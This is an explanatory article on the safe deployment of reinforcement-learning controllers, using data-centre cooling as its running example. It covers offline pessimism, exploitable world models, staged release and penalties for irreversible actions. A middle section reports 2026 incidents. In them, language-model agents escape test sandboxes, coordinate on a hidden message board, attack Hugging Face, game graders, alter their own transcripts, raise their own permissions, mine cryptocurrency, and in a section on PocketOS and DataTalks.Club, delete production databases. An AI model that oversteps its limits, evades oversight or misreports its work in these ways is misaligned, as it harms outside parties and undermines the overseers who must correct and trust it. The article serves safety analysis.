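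A pessimistic agent passes up good actions that the records don't cover. Suppose the model predicts 40 kWh at 23 °C, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 38 kWh at 25 °C, with a standard deviation of 1. With a penalty of three standard deviations, the agent compares 40.3 kWh with 41 kWh and stays at 23 °C. If the prediction of 38 kWh was right, it misses the saving, just like an agent that has stopped exploring. The records don't have to cover everything, though. Rawat explains that the guarantee for one such method depends on how well they cover the states and actions of the best policy. That helps if the operators have varied the settings over the years, but not if the old controller always did the same thing.

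Pessimism also relies on knowing where the model is unreliable. Several networks trained on the same narrow records can all make similar errors, and the penalty is then small because it depends on how much they disagree.

### Can an imperfect model be safe?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* turns this worry into a theorem. A transition model $T$ gives the probability of each next state after each action. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ if the plant behaves according to $T$. Two models $T$ and $T'$ are exploitable if there are two policies such that

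$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi).$$

If a simulator of a data hall leaves out the hot air that leaks in the real hall, a policy that runs the hall warm may score higher in the simulator, while a cooler policy scores higher in the real hall once the reward counts the rack that overheats. An owner who trusts the simulator will wrongly choose the warmer policy.

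The theorem has the same form as Skalse and colleagues' first theorem about rewards. If the action probabilities can all vary a little, any two models are exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help here either. The proof uses small changes to a policy. If some change raises the score in the twin and lowers it in the plant, the policies before and after it are the pair required by the definition of exploitability. If no policy has such a change, the two scores always rise together, and the models rank the policies identically.

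The parallel with rewards fails for finite sets of policies. An imperfect but safe reward nearly always exists for such a set, but the new paper gives a counterexample for models and leaves open which conditions would guarantee a safe model. The mathematics is harder for models because return is a weighted sum of rewards, whereas an error in the transitions affects every later state. The difference matters little in practice to an owner comparing five frozen policies, because a digital twin will still rank them correctly if their returns differ by more than its errors.

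The theorem counts even tiny reversals, so the paper also derives a safe horizon within which large ones are impossible. Suppose each reward lies between 0 and 1. Let $\delta$ be the largest share of probability that the twin puts on the wrong next states, over all states and actions. Then the plant and the twin can't each prefer a different policy by more than $\varepsilon$ as long as the agent's effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is at most

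$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

With $\delta = 0.01$ and a tolerance of one point, $H$ is 11 steps, or 55 minutes in the cooling example. To plan 100 steps ahead with the same tolerance, the twin's $\delta$ must be about 0.0001. If the owner plans 100 steps ahead with $\delta = 0.01$, the formula allows reversals of up to about 50 points, when the highest possible return is 100.

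These are worst cases, and a real twin may do much better. The measure also gives no credit for near misses. If 26.5 °C and 26.6 °C count as separate states, a twin that always confuses them has a $\delta$ of 1. Nobody can therefore convert the data-centre twin's small percentage errors into a safe horizon. The useful lesson is how quickly the required accuracy rises as the agent plans further ahead, which it must do to account for wear and other slow damage.

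### When the plant changes

Even a perfect digital twin goes out of date as equipment ages and customers bring new kinds of work. Ullah and colleagues cite evidence that synchronised AI training makes power use swing sharply, whereas many control studies assume a smooth load. The controller can also cause such changes. If it makes computing cheaper, customers may buy more, pushing the hall's load above anything in the records. None of the 28 control studies that Ullah and colleagues reviewed allowed for this effect, and they found no data showing how strong it is.

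How quickly a model goes stale varies. In August 2019, Yan and colleagues tested versions of their streaming predictor trained in February, March, April and May against one retrained every day. To their surprise, they found no significant difference. But they tested each version on only 106 to 131 days of viewing, and they calculate that even a year of viewing per method would not be enough to detect a 20% difference in stalling. The test therefore rules out a collapse in performance over six months, but not a moderate decline.

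New data can also mislead, because the controller's actions affect them. The old cooling controller speeds up the fans when the racks are hot, so its records pair fast fans with hot racks. A naive model trained on these records could predict that slowing the fans would cool the room.

*CausalSim* (Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues, 2022) measured this kind of error with data from the same streaming site. Video streaming simulators usually replay the download speeds recorded in past sessions. But those speeds depend partly on the algorithm that was running, because a connection takes time to reach full speed and small chunks of video finish downloading before it does. A standard replay predicted that a retuned algorithm would stall 1.34 times as much as the simple rule, but on the live site it stalled 0.7 times as much. The retuning had been guided by the paper's own simulator, which estimates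 the underlying state of the network and cut prediction errors by about half. But that simulator needs data from a trial that assigns algorithms at random, so somebody still has to experiment on the live system.

Safeguards can corrupt the records too. Suppose the agent requests 27 °C, the building system overrides it and sends 24 °C, and the log stores the request. The agent then learns that 27 °C keeps the racks cool. After a month-long trial in a home, *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) recommends removing data points where the chosen and implemented actions differ. Logging the action that took effect would be better than removing the data point, because the owner most needs to know about the overridden requests.

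### Releasing a policy in stages

Since neither a simulator nor past records can settle how a policy will behave, careful owners give it control gradually. A typical release has four stages:

1. **Hardware tests.** The policy runs real equipment that nobody depends on, such as a test room with a few servers. This exposes delays, faulty sensors and wrong units.
2. **Shadow running.** The policy receives live data and logs its decisions, while the old controller stays in charge. This exposes crashes, missing inputs and forbidden settings at no risk to the plant.
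3. **Control of a small part.** The policy runs a few cooling units or serves a small share of users, and operators can switch it off.
4. **Wider control.** The owner adds units, hours and seasons as results come in.

Shadow running can't show how the plant would respond to the agent, because the old controller is still running the plant. Suppose the old controller holds 23 °C while the shadow agent proposes 25 °C every five minutes. The readings stay cool, so each proposal looks harmless. If the agent were in charge, the hall would warm up over the next hour, and the agent would face readings that never occurred during the shadow run. The log records 288 proposals a day, but never what happens after one is carried out. An engineer could estimate the missing response with a model, but the test would then be only as accurate as the model.

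Research on self-driving cars shows how much this matters. Developers can score a driving system on recorded trips, where its decisions change nothing, or in a simulator where the traffic reacts. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results of both kinds. Across seven systems, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path had no significant correlation with driving score in the reactive simulator (−0.36), and the system with the smallest distance came second to last. One reason is that small deviations can build up until the car is in a position that isn't in the recording. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that tests on recordings can't measure whether a system recovers from its mistakes. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that these tests often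 penalise a valid alternative to what the human did. Similarly, a shadow agent that disagrees with the old controller may be right.

A better score makes logged decisions more informative. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 across eight systems for a score based on collisions, departures from the road and progress along the route. But the system that ranked third on recordings ranked fifth in the reactive simulator, where it lost points because excessive caution made it drive too slowly. For a shadow run in the data hall, this suggests checking each proposal against the plant's limits and goals, as well as counting how often the agent agrees with the old controller.

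Giving the agent control of part of the live system shows how the real system responds, but the parts it doesn't control can hide its mistakes. If the agent runs 4 of 11 cooling units and cools too little, the other seven can work harder to make up for it. Once the agent runs all 11, no other units are left to compensate, so each extension of its control is a new experiment. A rollout that finishes in spring also leaves the policy untested in August conditions.

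The stages also cover only one version of a policy. Gazi and colleagues describe RL in practice as a cycle of deployment, offline analysis and redeployment. An owner who retrains every night can't give each version a four-week release. They can test the retraining procedure instead, but a procedure that has produced good policies for thirty nights can still produce a bad one the next.

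## What has happened when agents trained by RL reached live computer systems?

A staged release assumes that the owner decides when an agent may act on a live system. Since late 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba have each reported that language-model agents reached live systems before they were meant to, while their developers were still training or testing them. OpenAI's account gives the most detail about what training had rewarded.

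### What OpenAI's training rewarded

In May and June 2026, OpenAI began RL training runs for several research models that it did not intend to release. In July, it ran cybersecurity evaluations on one of these models and on GPT-5.6 Sol. During these evaluations, agents left their test environment and entered the systems of other companies, mainly Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

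The behaviour started in training, with faulty tasks. According to OpenAI, on 8 May an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using linked files that it could not open because it had no internet access. The task was unintentionally impossible. The agent kept looking for another way and tried and failed to get online. Four days later, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking other agents for it, although each was supposed to work alone. Others found such notes and added their own, and the exchange grew into a message board. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet, partly by using information from the board.

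Agents sometimes earned reward through unintended methods. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, and could test only by comparing outputs. It gained access to the hidden original, submitted a copy, and received a positive reward. Another had to publish a post that showed a particular time, on a social media site set up for the task. The site offered no way to set the time, so the agent gave itself broader permissions on the machine and used them to change the time, for which it was also rewarded.

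Both rewards were too narrow because they covered only the result, not how the agent got it. Impossible tasks make this error worse, because only unintended methods can succeed on them. Suppose training compares 16 attempts at such a task, with 1 point for success and 0 for failure. In 15 of them the agent fails or gives up, and in one it finds a shortcut. The average score is 0.0625, so the shortcut scores 0.94 above average and becomes more likely. The honest attempts score 0.06 below average and become slightly less likely.

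After the incident, OpenAI searched the models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work, for signs of such habits. In a training run that contributed to the main model in the July events, agents probed the infrastructure more often as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kinds, such as sharing data, rose sharply. Most of the cheating was simpler, such as finding an answer on a public website. OpenAI adds that cheating is hard to define in training, since users sometimes want a hidden shortcut.

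### Tasks that no model had solved

The July evaluation, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, the agent must exploit a specific weakness in a program to retrieve secret text called a flag. OpenAI reports that 198 of the tasks (22%) had never been solved by any of its models. Yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one of the other 700.

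Time explains part of this difference, because an agent that can't solve its task keeps working after one that succeeds would have stopped, and so has longer to look around. OpenAI found that agents were also more likely to join the board when allowed more reasoning. But the impossibility of the task seems to have mattered in itself. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had a task that could not be solved as intended. The three investigators, from the evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI.

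When conflicting limits left BCOOLER no permissible action, the old controller took over. The ExploitGym agents had no such exit.

Designers can reward an agent for stopping, but it is hard to choose the size of the reward. Suppose success earns 1 point and giving up earns 0.1. Giving up then scores better on average than any attempt with a 5% chance of success, so the agent would avoid a shortcut with those odds, but it would also abandon hard tasks that it could sometimes solve honestly. Designers can avoid this by rewarding the agent for giving up only on impossible tasks, provided they know which those are. OpenAI had only a list of tasks that no model had solved. Anthropic's solution is to deliberately break working tasks, then reward the agent only if it accepts failure and doesn't try to get round the obstacle.

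### Agents working for an imagined grader

The July agents were frozen policies. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them. About 1,200 used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents that found the board refused to join the attack, but Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) notes that none of the 1,200 alerted a human. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but continued, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it."

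OpenAI describes the agents as cheating by looking for solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring program worked. Within hours of setting up the board, agents found a way to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent the following days looking for ways to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so this work did not raise their scores.

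This fits what Højmark and colleagues found in o3, a tendency to do whatever the model believes the grader rewards. A simple habit of finishing tasks explains the July events less well, because an agent with that habit might cheat to get the flag but would have little reason to spend days disguising how it did so. No reward was available, and the agents were wrong about the scorer, so a mistaken belief about a grader was enough to cause the behaviour.

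Agents also tried to alter the records of their own work. Wijk and colleagues found small alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts they checked, where the recorded command differed from the one that ran. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. These findings are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records. Either way, an owner investigating an incident involving a language-model agent can't assume that the agent's own transcript is accurate.

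### Four chances to stop it

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble several times before they understood what was happening.

| Date (2026) | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents using the internet without permission | Training continued, and the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
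| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual activity inside the research network, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity knocked out a shared service, and responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it | Staff rebuilt the service and closed the known weaknesses, and evaluations resumed on 7 July |
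| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity on research accounts | Staff stopped the evaluation and connected it to Hugging Face the next day |

The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, so the June alert came two weeks before the damage and the final alert about six days after it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

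The June decision is the hardest to defend, because the responders had correctly identified the source and had found that agents were using the shared service as a message board. However, a cybersecurity evaluation produces suspicious activity by design, which makes a true alarm easy to dismiss. The July repair removed the flaws the agents had used but left the same agents with the same unsolvable tasks, and by 8 July they were online again.

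After 19 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and cut off most of the research environment's internet access. By 23 July it had shut down the known workloads of the model family behind the attack and locked away the weights, though on 29 July it found one more version still running. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the main model and models derived from it. OpenAI also paused RL training on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. An operator could have stopped the June run with far less disruption.

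### ROME's cryptocurrency mining

The coding agent ROME did something stranger, taking actions that seem to have had no connection with its tasks. *Let It Flow* reports that the first sign came early one morning, when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the team's training servers. The engineers suspected a misconfigured network or an outside attacker. But the violations kept recurring in different runs, so they compared the alert times with their training records. The traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code, and the logs showed that the agent had started the steps that caused it.

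The agent had used the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency, which slowed training and raised costs. In one case it had also opened a type of connection to an outside address that can let outsiders access the machine. Neither action was requested in any prompt or needed to complete the tasks. The team calls these events "instrumental side effects" of tool use under RL optimisation.

The matching times and logs are good evidence that the agent did the mining, but much weaker evidence that RL caused it. "Instrumental" would mean that mining helped the agent earn reward, but the team found that the tasks did not require it. "Side effect" is more plausible, since RL often reinforces everything an agent did in a successful attempt, including steps that contributed nothing. However, if ROME solves 40% of its tasks whether or not it mines, mining appears at the same rate in successes and failures,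 so the upward and downward adjustments cancel on average. Mining could still become more frequent for a while by chance, but steady growth would need some link between mining and success.

The team also saw no clear pattern in when the violations recurred. If reward had been strengthening this behaviour, the violations should have become more frequent as training proceeded.

The mining could have other explanations. ROME's earlier training included about a million code repositories, which probably contained mining software, so it may have learned to mine by imitation and then done so while exploring. Software that the agent installed for its task could also have contained a hidden miner, although the team's description of the logs makes this less likely. It would help to compare how often the model mined before and after RL, and in rewarded and unrewarded episodes.

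Whatever caused the behaviour, a reward that covered only the coding tasks could not reliably have corrected it. The engineers learned of the problem only because the firewall was outside the training system. They have since built training scenarios that cover this kind of behaviour, and one of their stated aims is for agents never to take an irreversible action without explicit authorisation.

### Anthropic's four incidents

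In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents. In each, a model was given a fictional target in a cybersecurity exercise and told it had no internet access. A configuration error had left the connection open, and the models broke into real systems. The incidents involved four models and seven runs of 10 to 34 hours each. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

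Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three incidents in July. At the time, Anthropic considered them closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew this view in the September assessment, which found that the models pursued their task recklessly and interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning.

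The main evidence comes from replaying the incidents. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in its own transcript after editing the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 single results from the incident without the preceding history. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than the model had been during the attack, so the clues were recognisable and the model had explained them away.

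The other models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it, because the company had the same name as the fictional target. The model attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model tested whether the internet it could access was real, wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica, and stopped when it realised its mistake. This was partly luck, because the model stopped in only about 5.5% of replays from that point.

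Anthropic looked for a cause in training and found no single one. A classifier detected mild biased reasoning in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in RL and 2.0% late in RL, so RL did not seem to be strengthening it. In about one episode in 4,000, the model justified a reckless or dishonest act by saying that its surroundings were simulated. These cases were concentrated in computer-use tasks, some of which had faults that blocked the intended solution, much like OpenAI's spreadsheet task. The model was right that those tasks were simulated. Anthropic suggests that so much training in simulations may incline a model to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. An agent trained in a power-grid simulator could make the same mistake on the real grid, if it can reason about where it is.

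Anthropic left a set of exercises in respecting boundaries out of the final Mythos 5's training, partly because it feared they would make the model lazy. It later took a version from midway through training and continued training it with a broader set of such exercises. That version's average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now calls leaving the exercises out a mistake.

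### How much did training contribute?

The software developer Willison (2026) suspected in early August that training was the key to OpenAI's incident. OpenAI is more cautious, saying in its summary only that reinforcement of these habits "may have contributed". Its evidence is that probing became more common during training and the finished model then probed live systems. But OpenAI improved its search for such behaviour after learning what had happened, and it had no comparison model that was identical except for being trained without the faulty rewards. Wijk and colleagues did not examine the training runs, so their investigation did not independently confirm that training contributed.

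The rebuilt message board suggests that agents may have picked up the habit in training. The July repair had erased the old board, but agents set up a new one by a different method the day after evaluations resumed. They couldn't have read about this on the old board, so they either brought the habit from training or invented it again. The model that led the rebuilding had trained during the weeks when the first board existed. But OpenAI found that an agent had already left a file in the same shared service on 20 April, before those training runs began. So training on these particular tasks wasn't necessary for the first step, though it may have made the later ones much more likely.

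Anthropic ran something closer to an experiment. It built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack and tested eight of its ordinary models, plus a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained in environments that reward cheating. That version attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, and the ordinary models never did. The margin of error on the 38% implies about 50 runs. If the others had as many, their true attack rate could still be as high as about 6%, but the difference would be far too large to be chance. The result shows that rewarding shortcuts can produce this behaviour. It does not show that this is what happened at OpenAI, where the training was different and nobody set out to encourage cheating.

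Anthropic found that biased reasoning didn't grow during RL. This is consistent with OpenAI's finding, because the companies measured different habits in different models. Together, the results suggest that the danger comes from particular faulty rewards, and that RL can also reduce it when designers reward stopping. It is therefore reasonable to believe that habits reinforced in training carried over into live systems in July, though nobody can say how much they contributed.

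The settings were also unusual. OpenAI and Anthropic had switched off safeguards that normally accompany their products because they wanted to measure the models' full abilities, and the evaluation tasks involved carrying out attacks. In a test after the incident, OpenAI found that its ordinary ChatGPT instructions and software could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure, without changing its weights. But a hundredth of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face is still seven, and these agents shared what they found, so one that succeeded could have helped others succeed.

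## Why are harmful actions hard to undo?

Switching off an agent prevents further actions but doesn't reverse earlier ones. Repair can fail because the earlier state no longer exists, the effects have spread to other systems or people, nobody noticed the harm in time, or the recovery tools are damaged too.

### Four obstacles in one data hall

Suppose the cooling agent sets the supply air far too warm at midnight, and an operator finds the fault at 6 a.m. The operator can restore the old setting with one command, but that doesn't repair a server that failed in the heat at 2 a.m.

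The effects may also have spread beyond the hall. Scheduling software may have moved computing jobs to a second hall, whose cooling plant then had to work harder, and a customer may have missed a deadline because their calculation crashed. The operator can move the jobs back, but the customer has still lost a night of computing.

If an agent that makes 12 decisions an hour introduces a fault at midnight, it will have taken 72 further actions by 6 a.m. These hardly matter for a temperature setting, where each new value overwrites the last, but in a database of orders, later actions build on earlier ones. Restoring the midnight copy removes the fault but also deletes six hours of genuine orders. Keeping those orders means checking which of them relied on the faulty data. If each of the 72 actions has a 99% chance of being reversed successfully, independently of the others, the chance of reversing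 all of them is $0.99^{72}$, or about 48%.

Backups don't help if a fault goes unnoticed for longer than the copies are kept. An owner who keeps daily copies for seven days has no clean copy left if a fault has been corrupting the records for ten days. One of Anthropic's test intrusions went unnoticed for months, according to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026). OpenAI's staff did not connect their alert to Hugging Face until a week after the agents had left.

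Finally, the backup server may stand in the same hot room as the original.

### Two deletions by agents, and one that probably wasn't

The clearest recent cases involve language-model agents doing routine work on computer systems. These agents had fixed policies and were not exploring, so the cases show the danger of acting without review rather than the danger of learning by trial and error.

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Crane, describes an incident from April 2026. A coding agent, the editor Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it found a mismatch in login credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a storage disk at the hosting company Railway. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated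 file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed deletions. The agent then deleted the live database with a single command, which took nine seconds.

Railway kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, so Crane lost access to those too. The newest copy he could use was three months old. Crane had noticed the loss and alerted Railway within ten minutes, but the next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had any record of them. He spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and e-mails.

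Crane published this account more than 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still couldn't tell him whether the data could be recovered. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway later restored it, apparently in full. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, also says the data was restored, and adds that the company keeps separate disaster copies off-site. It says the command only made the customer's backups look unavailable, whereas Crane believed they were gone. The distinction made no practical difference to a rental firm with customers queuing at the counter on Saturday morning.

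Whether a deletion can be undone can depend on the interface used to make it. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asked for any restore point from before the evening of 13 April. An employee replied that a deletion made through the API was immediate and permanent, while one made in the web dashboard could be reversed for 48 hours. Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API after the PocketOS incident.

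Crane also asked the agent to explain itself. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. Crane treats this reply as a confession. The claim that it guessed fits the facts, but a language model's later explanation of an action is weak evidence of what caused it.

*How I Dropped Our Production Database* describes the second case. Its author, alexeyondata, owns DataTalks.Club, a platform for online courses. He managed the platform's cloud equipment with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes equipment according to a written description and keeps a file listing what it manages. In February 2026 he ran Terraform through an agent, Claude Code, on a new computer that didn't have the file. Terraform therefore had no record of the existing equipment and started to build everything again.

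The owner noticed, stopped it, and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile he copied the old list from his previous computer. The agent unpacked it, so Terraform's list now described the live platform. The agent then announced that it would run the command that destroys everything on the list. The owner saw this and let the command run, because using Terraform to remove what Terraform had built sounded logical.

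The command removed the servers, the network, the automatic snapshots and a database with two and a half years of students' work. The owner rebuilt the equipment fairly quickly from its written description, but he couldn't rebuild the data that way. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud provider, found a snapshot he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion, including 1,943,200 rows in one table.

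In both cases the owner's backups failed and the provider happened to hold another copy. An owner can't rely on such a copy without knowing what the provider keeps and for how long.

Another loss, reported in October 2026, is a useful example of partial recovery, but it shouldn't count as a failure by an agent. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) repeated a claim by unnamed sources quoted in the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent had erased the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge*. *Did an AI agent delete an entire season of a Swedish reality show?* (Euronews, 2026) put the loss at hundreds of days of work and called the AI's role disputed. Five days later, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported that the broadcaster TV4 had investigated and found human error and a failed backup, with no AI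 involved. TV4 was investigating its own loss, but the only evidence that an agent was responsible comes from anonymous sources. The raw footage survived, so editors can cut the season again, and the premiere has moved from November to 2027.

### The same trouble without any learning

Automation that follows fixed rules has done damage that was just as hard to reverse. The best-documented case involved the American stockbroker Knight Capital, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission describes in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

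In July 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed new code on its servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned it on. When the market opened on 1 August, the old function kept sending orders to the market even after the customer orders behind them were filled. It made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with unwanted positions worth billions of dollars and lost more than $460 million on them.

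Knight faced all four obstacles. Each trade involved another party, so Knight could not cancel it alone, and the trades had moved prices for everyone else in the market. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the fault, but nobody acted on them. In one attempt at recovery, staff did further harm by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers as well.

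The AWS outage of October 2025 shows how damage can outlast its cause. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to the automation that maintains the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services rely on. One program writes plans that list the current addresses, and three copies of a second program put those plans into effect. One copy was running unusually late. It had checked only at the start that its plan was new enough, so it applied an old plan over a newer one. Another copy, which was clearing away outdated plans, then deleted this one while it was in use. The deletion removed every address for the service in the affected region and left the records in a state that the automation couldn't repair.

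Engineers found the cause within 50 minutes and restored the addresses after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the disruption lasted almost 12 more hours. During the outage, the system that manages AWS's physical servers lost its leases on them, and it needs those leases to start new virtual machines. When it tried to renew them all at once, they expired faster than it could finish, and the engineers had no established procedure for this. Some data-analysis clusters stayed down until the next morning. The fault also disabled internal tools that the engineers needed for the repair, and for nearly three hours customers couldn't open a support case.

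A trained agent can take a wider range of actions than an ordinary script. When the PocketOS agent met a credential mismatch, it looked for another way in, whereas an ordinary script would have stopped with an error message. Training that rewards finished tasks may encourage this persistence, as it seems to have done at OpenAI, although nobody has shown that it caused either deletion. Irreversibility is not specific to RL, and neither is speed, since no language-model agent in these cases came close to 1,500 actions a second.

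Attempts at repair were dangerous in all four cases. The PocketOS agent was trying to fix a login problem, the DataTalks.Club agent was removing duplicates, Knight was rolling back an update, and AWS's software was clearing away old plans. An engineer interviewed by TechTarget warns that an agent can make things worse by taking further actions based on its first mistake. Giving an agent the power to undo its actions therefore adds more actions that can go wrong.

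### Charging the agent for lost options

One technical answer is to include irreversibility in the reward. The simplest version penalises the agent if it can no longer return to its starting state. All irreversible actions then receive the same penalty, so scratching a server's case counts as much as burning down the server hall. After the first such action, further damage adds no penalty.

Relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed in 2018, instead measures how much the agent has lost. Let $R(x;y)$ be a number between 0 and 1 that says how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$. If the quickest route takes $n$ steps, then $R(x;y) = \gamma_r^{\,n}$, with $\gamma_r$ slightly below 1. The penalty compares the current state $s_t$ with a baseline state $s'_t$:

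$$d(s_t;s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t;s) - R(s_t;s),\,0\big).$$

The sum runs over all $|S|$ possible states, and the maximum ensures that only losses count.

The formula treats reversibility as a matter of degree. For example, suppose a hall has four states: the compressor is working or burnt out, and the air is cool or warm. The baseline is a working compressor with cool air, and $\gamma_r$ is 0.999. Switching to warm air incurs almost no penalty, because the agent can switch back at the next step. Burning out the compressor permanently makes two of the four states unreachable, so the penalty is about 0.5. If a technician can replace the compressor within a week, or 2,016 steps, the reachability of those two states is about $0.999^{2016} \approx 0.13$, and the penalty falls to about 0.43.

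A real plant has far too many states to list. Attainable utility preservation, from work by Alex Turner and colleagues that began in 2019, replaces the states with a set of $n$ auxiliary goals, which can be arbitrary. It asks how much each action changes the agent's ability to achieve them. In simplified form, the agent maximises

$$R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|,$$

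where $Q_i(s,a)$ is the score the agent could still achieve on goal $i$ after action $a$, $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The next table uses one auxiliary goal, to deliver as much cooling as possible over the coming day. "Doing nothing" means holding the current setting, and $\lambda$ is 0.2. All the numbers are invented.

| Action | Reward (minus kWh) | Cooling still attainable | Penalty | Total |
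|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the setting | −40 | 100 | 0 | −40 |
| Raise the setting by 1 °C | −38 | 99 | 0.2 | −38.2 |
| Overload a compressor | −36 | 60 | 8 | −44 |
| Start up a repaired chiller | −37 | 140 | 8 | −45 |

The penalty stops the agent from overloading the compressor. Instead, the agent raises the setting by a degree, which is what the owner would want. But the penalty also discourages the agent from starting the repaired chiller, which would save energy and harm nobody. The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses because Turner and colleagues also wanted to discourage agents from gathering power. Relative reachability wouldn't penalise starting the chiller, but it also wouldn't restrain an agent that was acquiring control it didn't need.

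Both methods depend on the baseline. Three choices are common, and each can mislead.

- **The starting state.** If staff scrap an old chiller, the hall has fewer options than it had at the start. The agent pays for that loss, so it gains by preventing the staff from removing the chiller.
- **What would have happened if the agent had never acted.** Suppose a rack would have failed without the agent, and the agent earned a reward for saving it. If the penalty counts every difference from the baseline, the working rack keeps costing the agent points, and it can stop the charge by letting the rack fail after all.
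- **Doing nothing at this step only.** This removes both of those incentives, and the formula for attainable utility uses it. Someone still has to define "nothing". Holding a setting through a hot afternoon may overheat the hall. If "nothing" means stopping the plant, even an action that ruins one compressor can look harmless by comparison.

More fundamentally, these penalties measure the agent's options, not other people's. The PocketOS agent could still write code just as well after the deletion, so unless one of its auxiliary goals depended on the bookings, the penalty would have been close to zero even though the rental firms lost their records. Like a large penalty for accidents, a penalty for lost options also can't prevent a first disaster that the agent has no way to predict.

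Published tests of the penalty have mostly used small grid worlds and games. In a language model whose weights are frozen, the penalty could work only through behaviour learned in training.

### Predicting what can be reversed

An agent could also learn from data which actions are reversible. In 2021, Nathan Grinsztajn and colleagues proposed doing this by training a network to predict which of two observations from the same run came first. If its predictions are no better than chance, the system probably moves freely between the two states. If they are nearly always right, something has probably changed permanently.

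A network that guesses which of two states came first would be right about half the time for data hall temperatures of 23 °C and 25 °C, because each comes before the other about equally often. A burnt-out compressor always comes after a working one, so the network would get that order right almost every time. The agent can then avoid actions that look irreversible. This method needs neither a list of dangerous actions nor a reward. It has worked in simulations such as Sokoban, a puzzle in which a box pushed into a corner is stuck.

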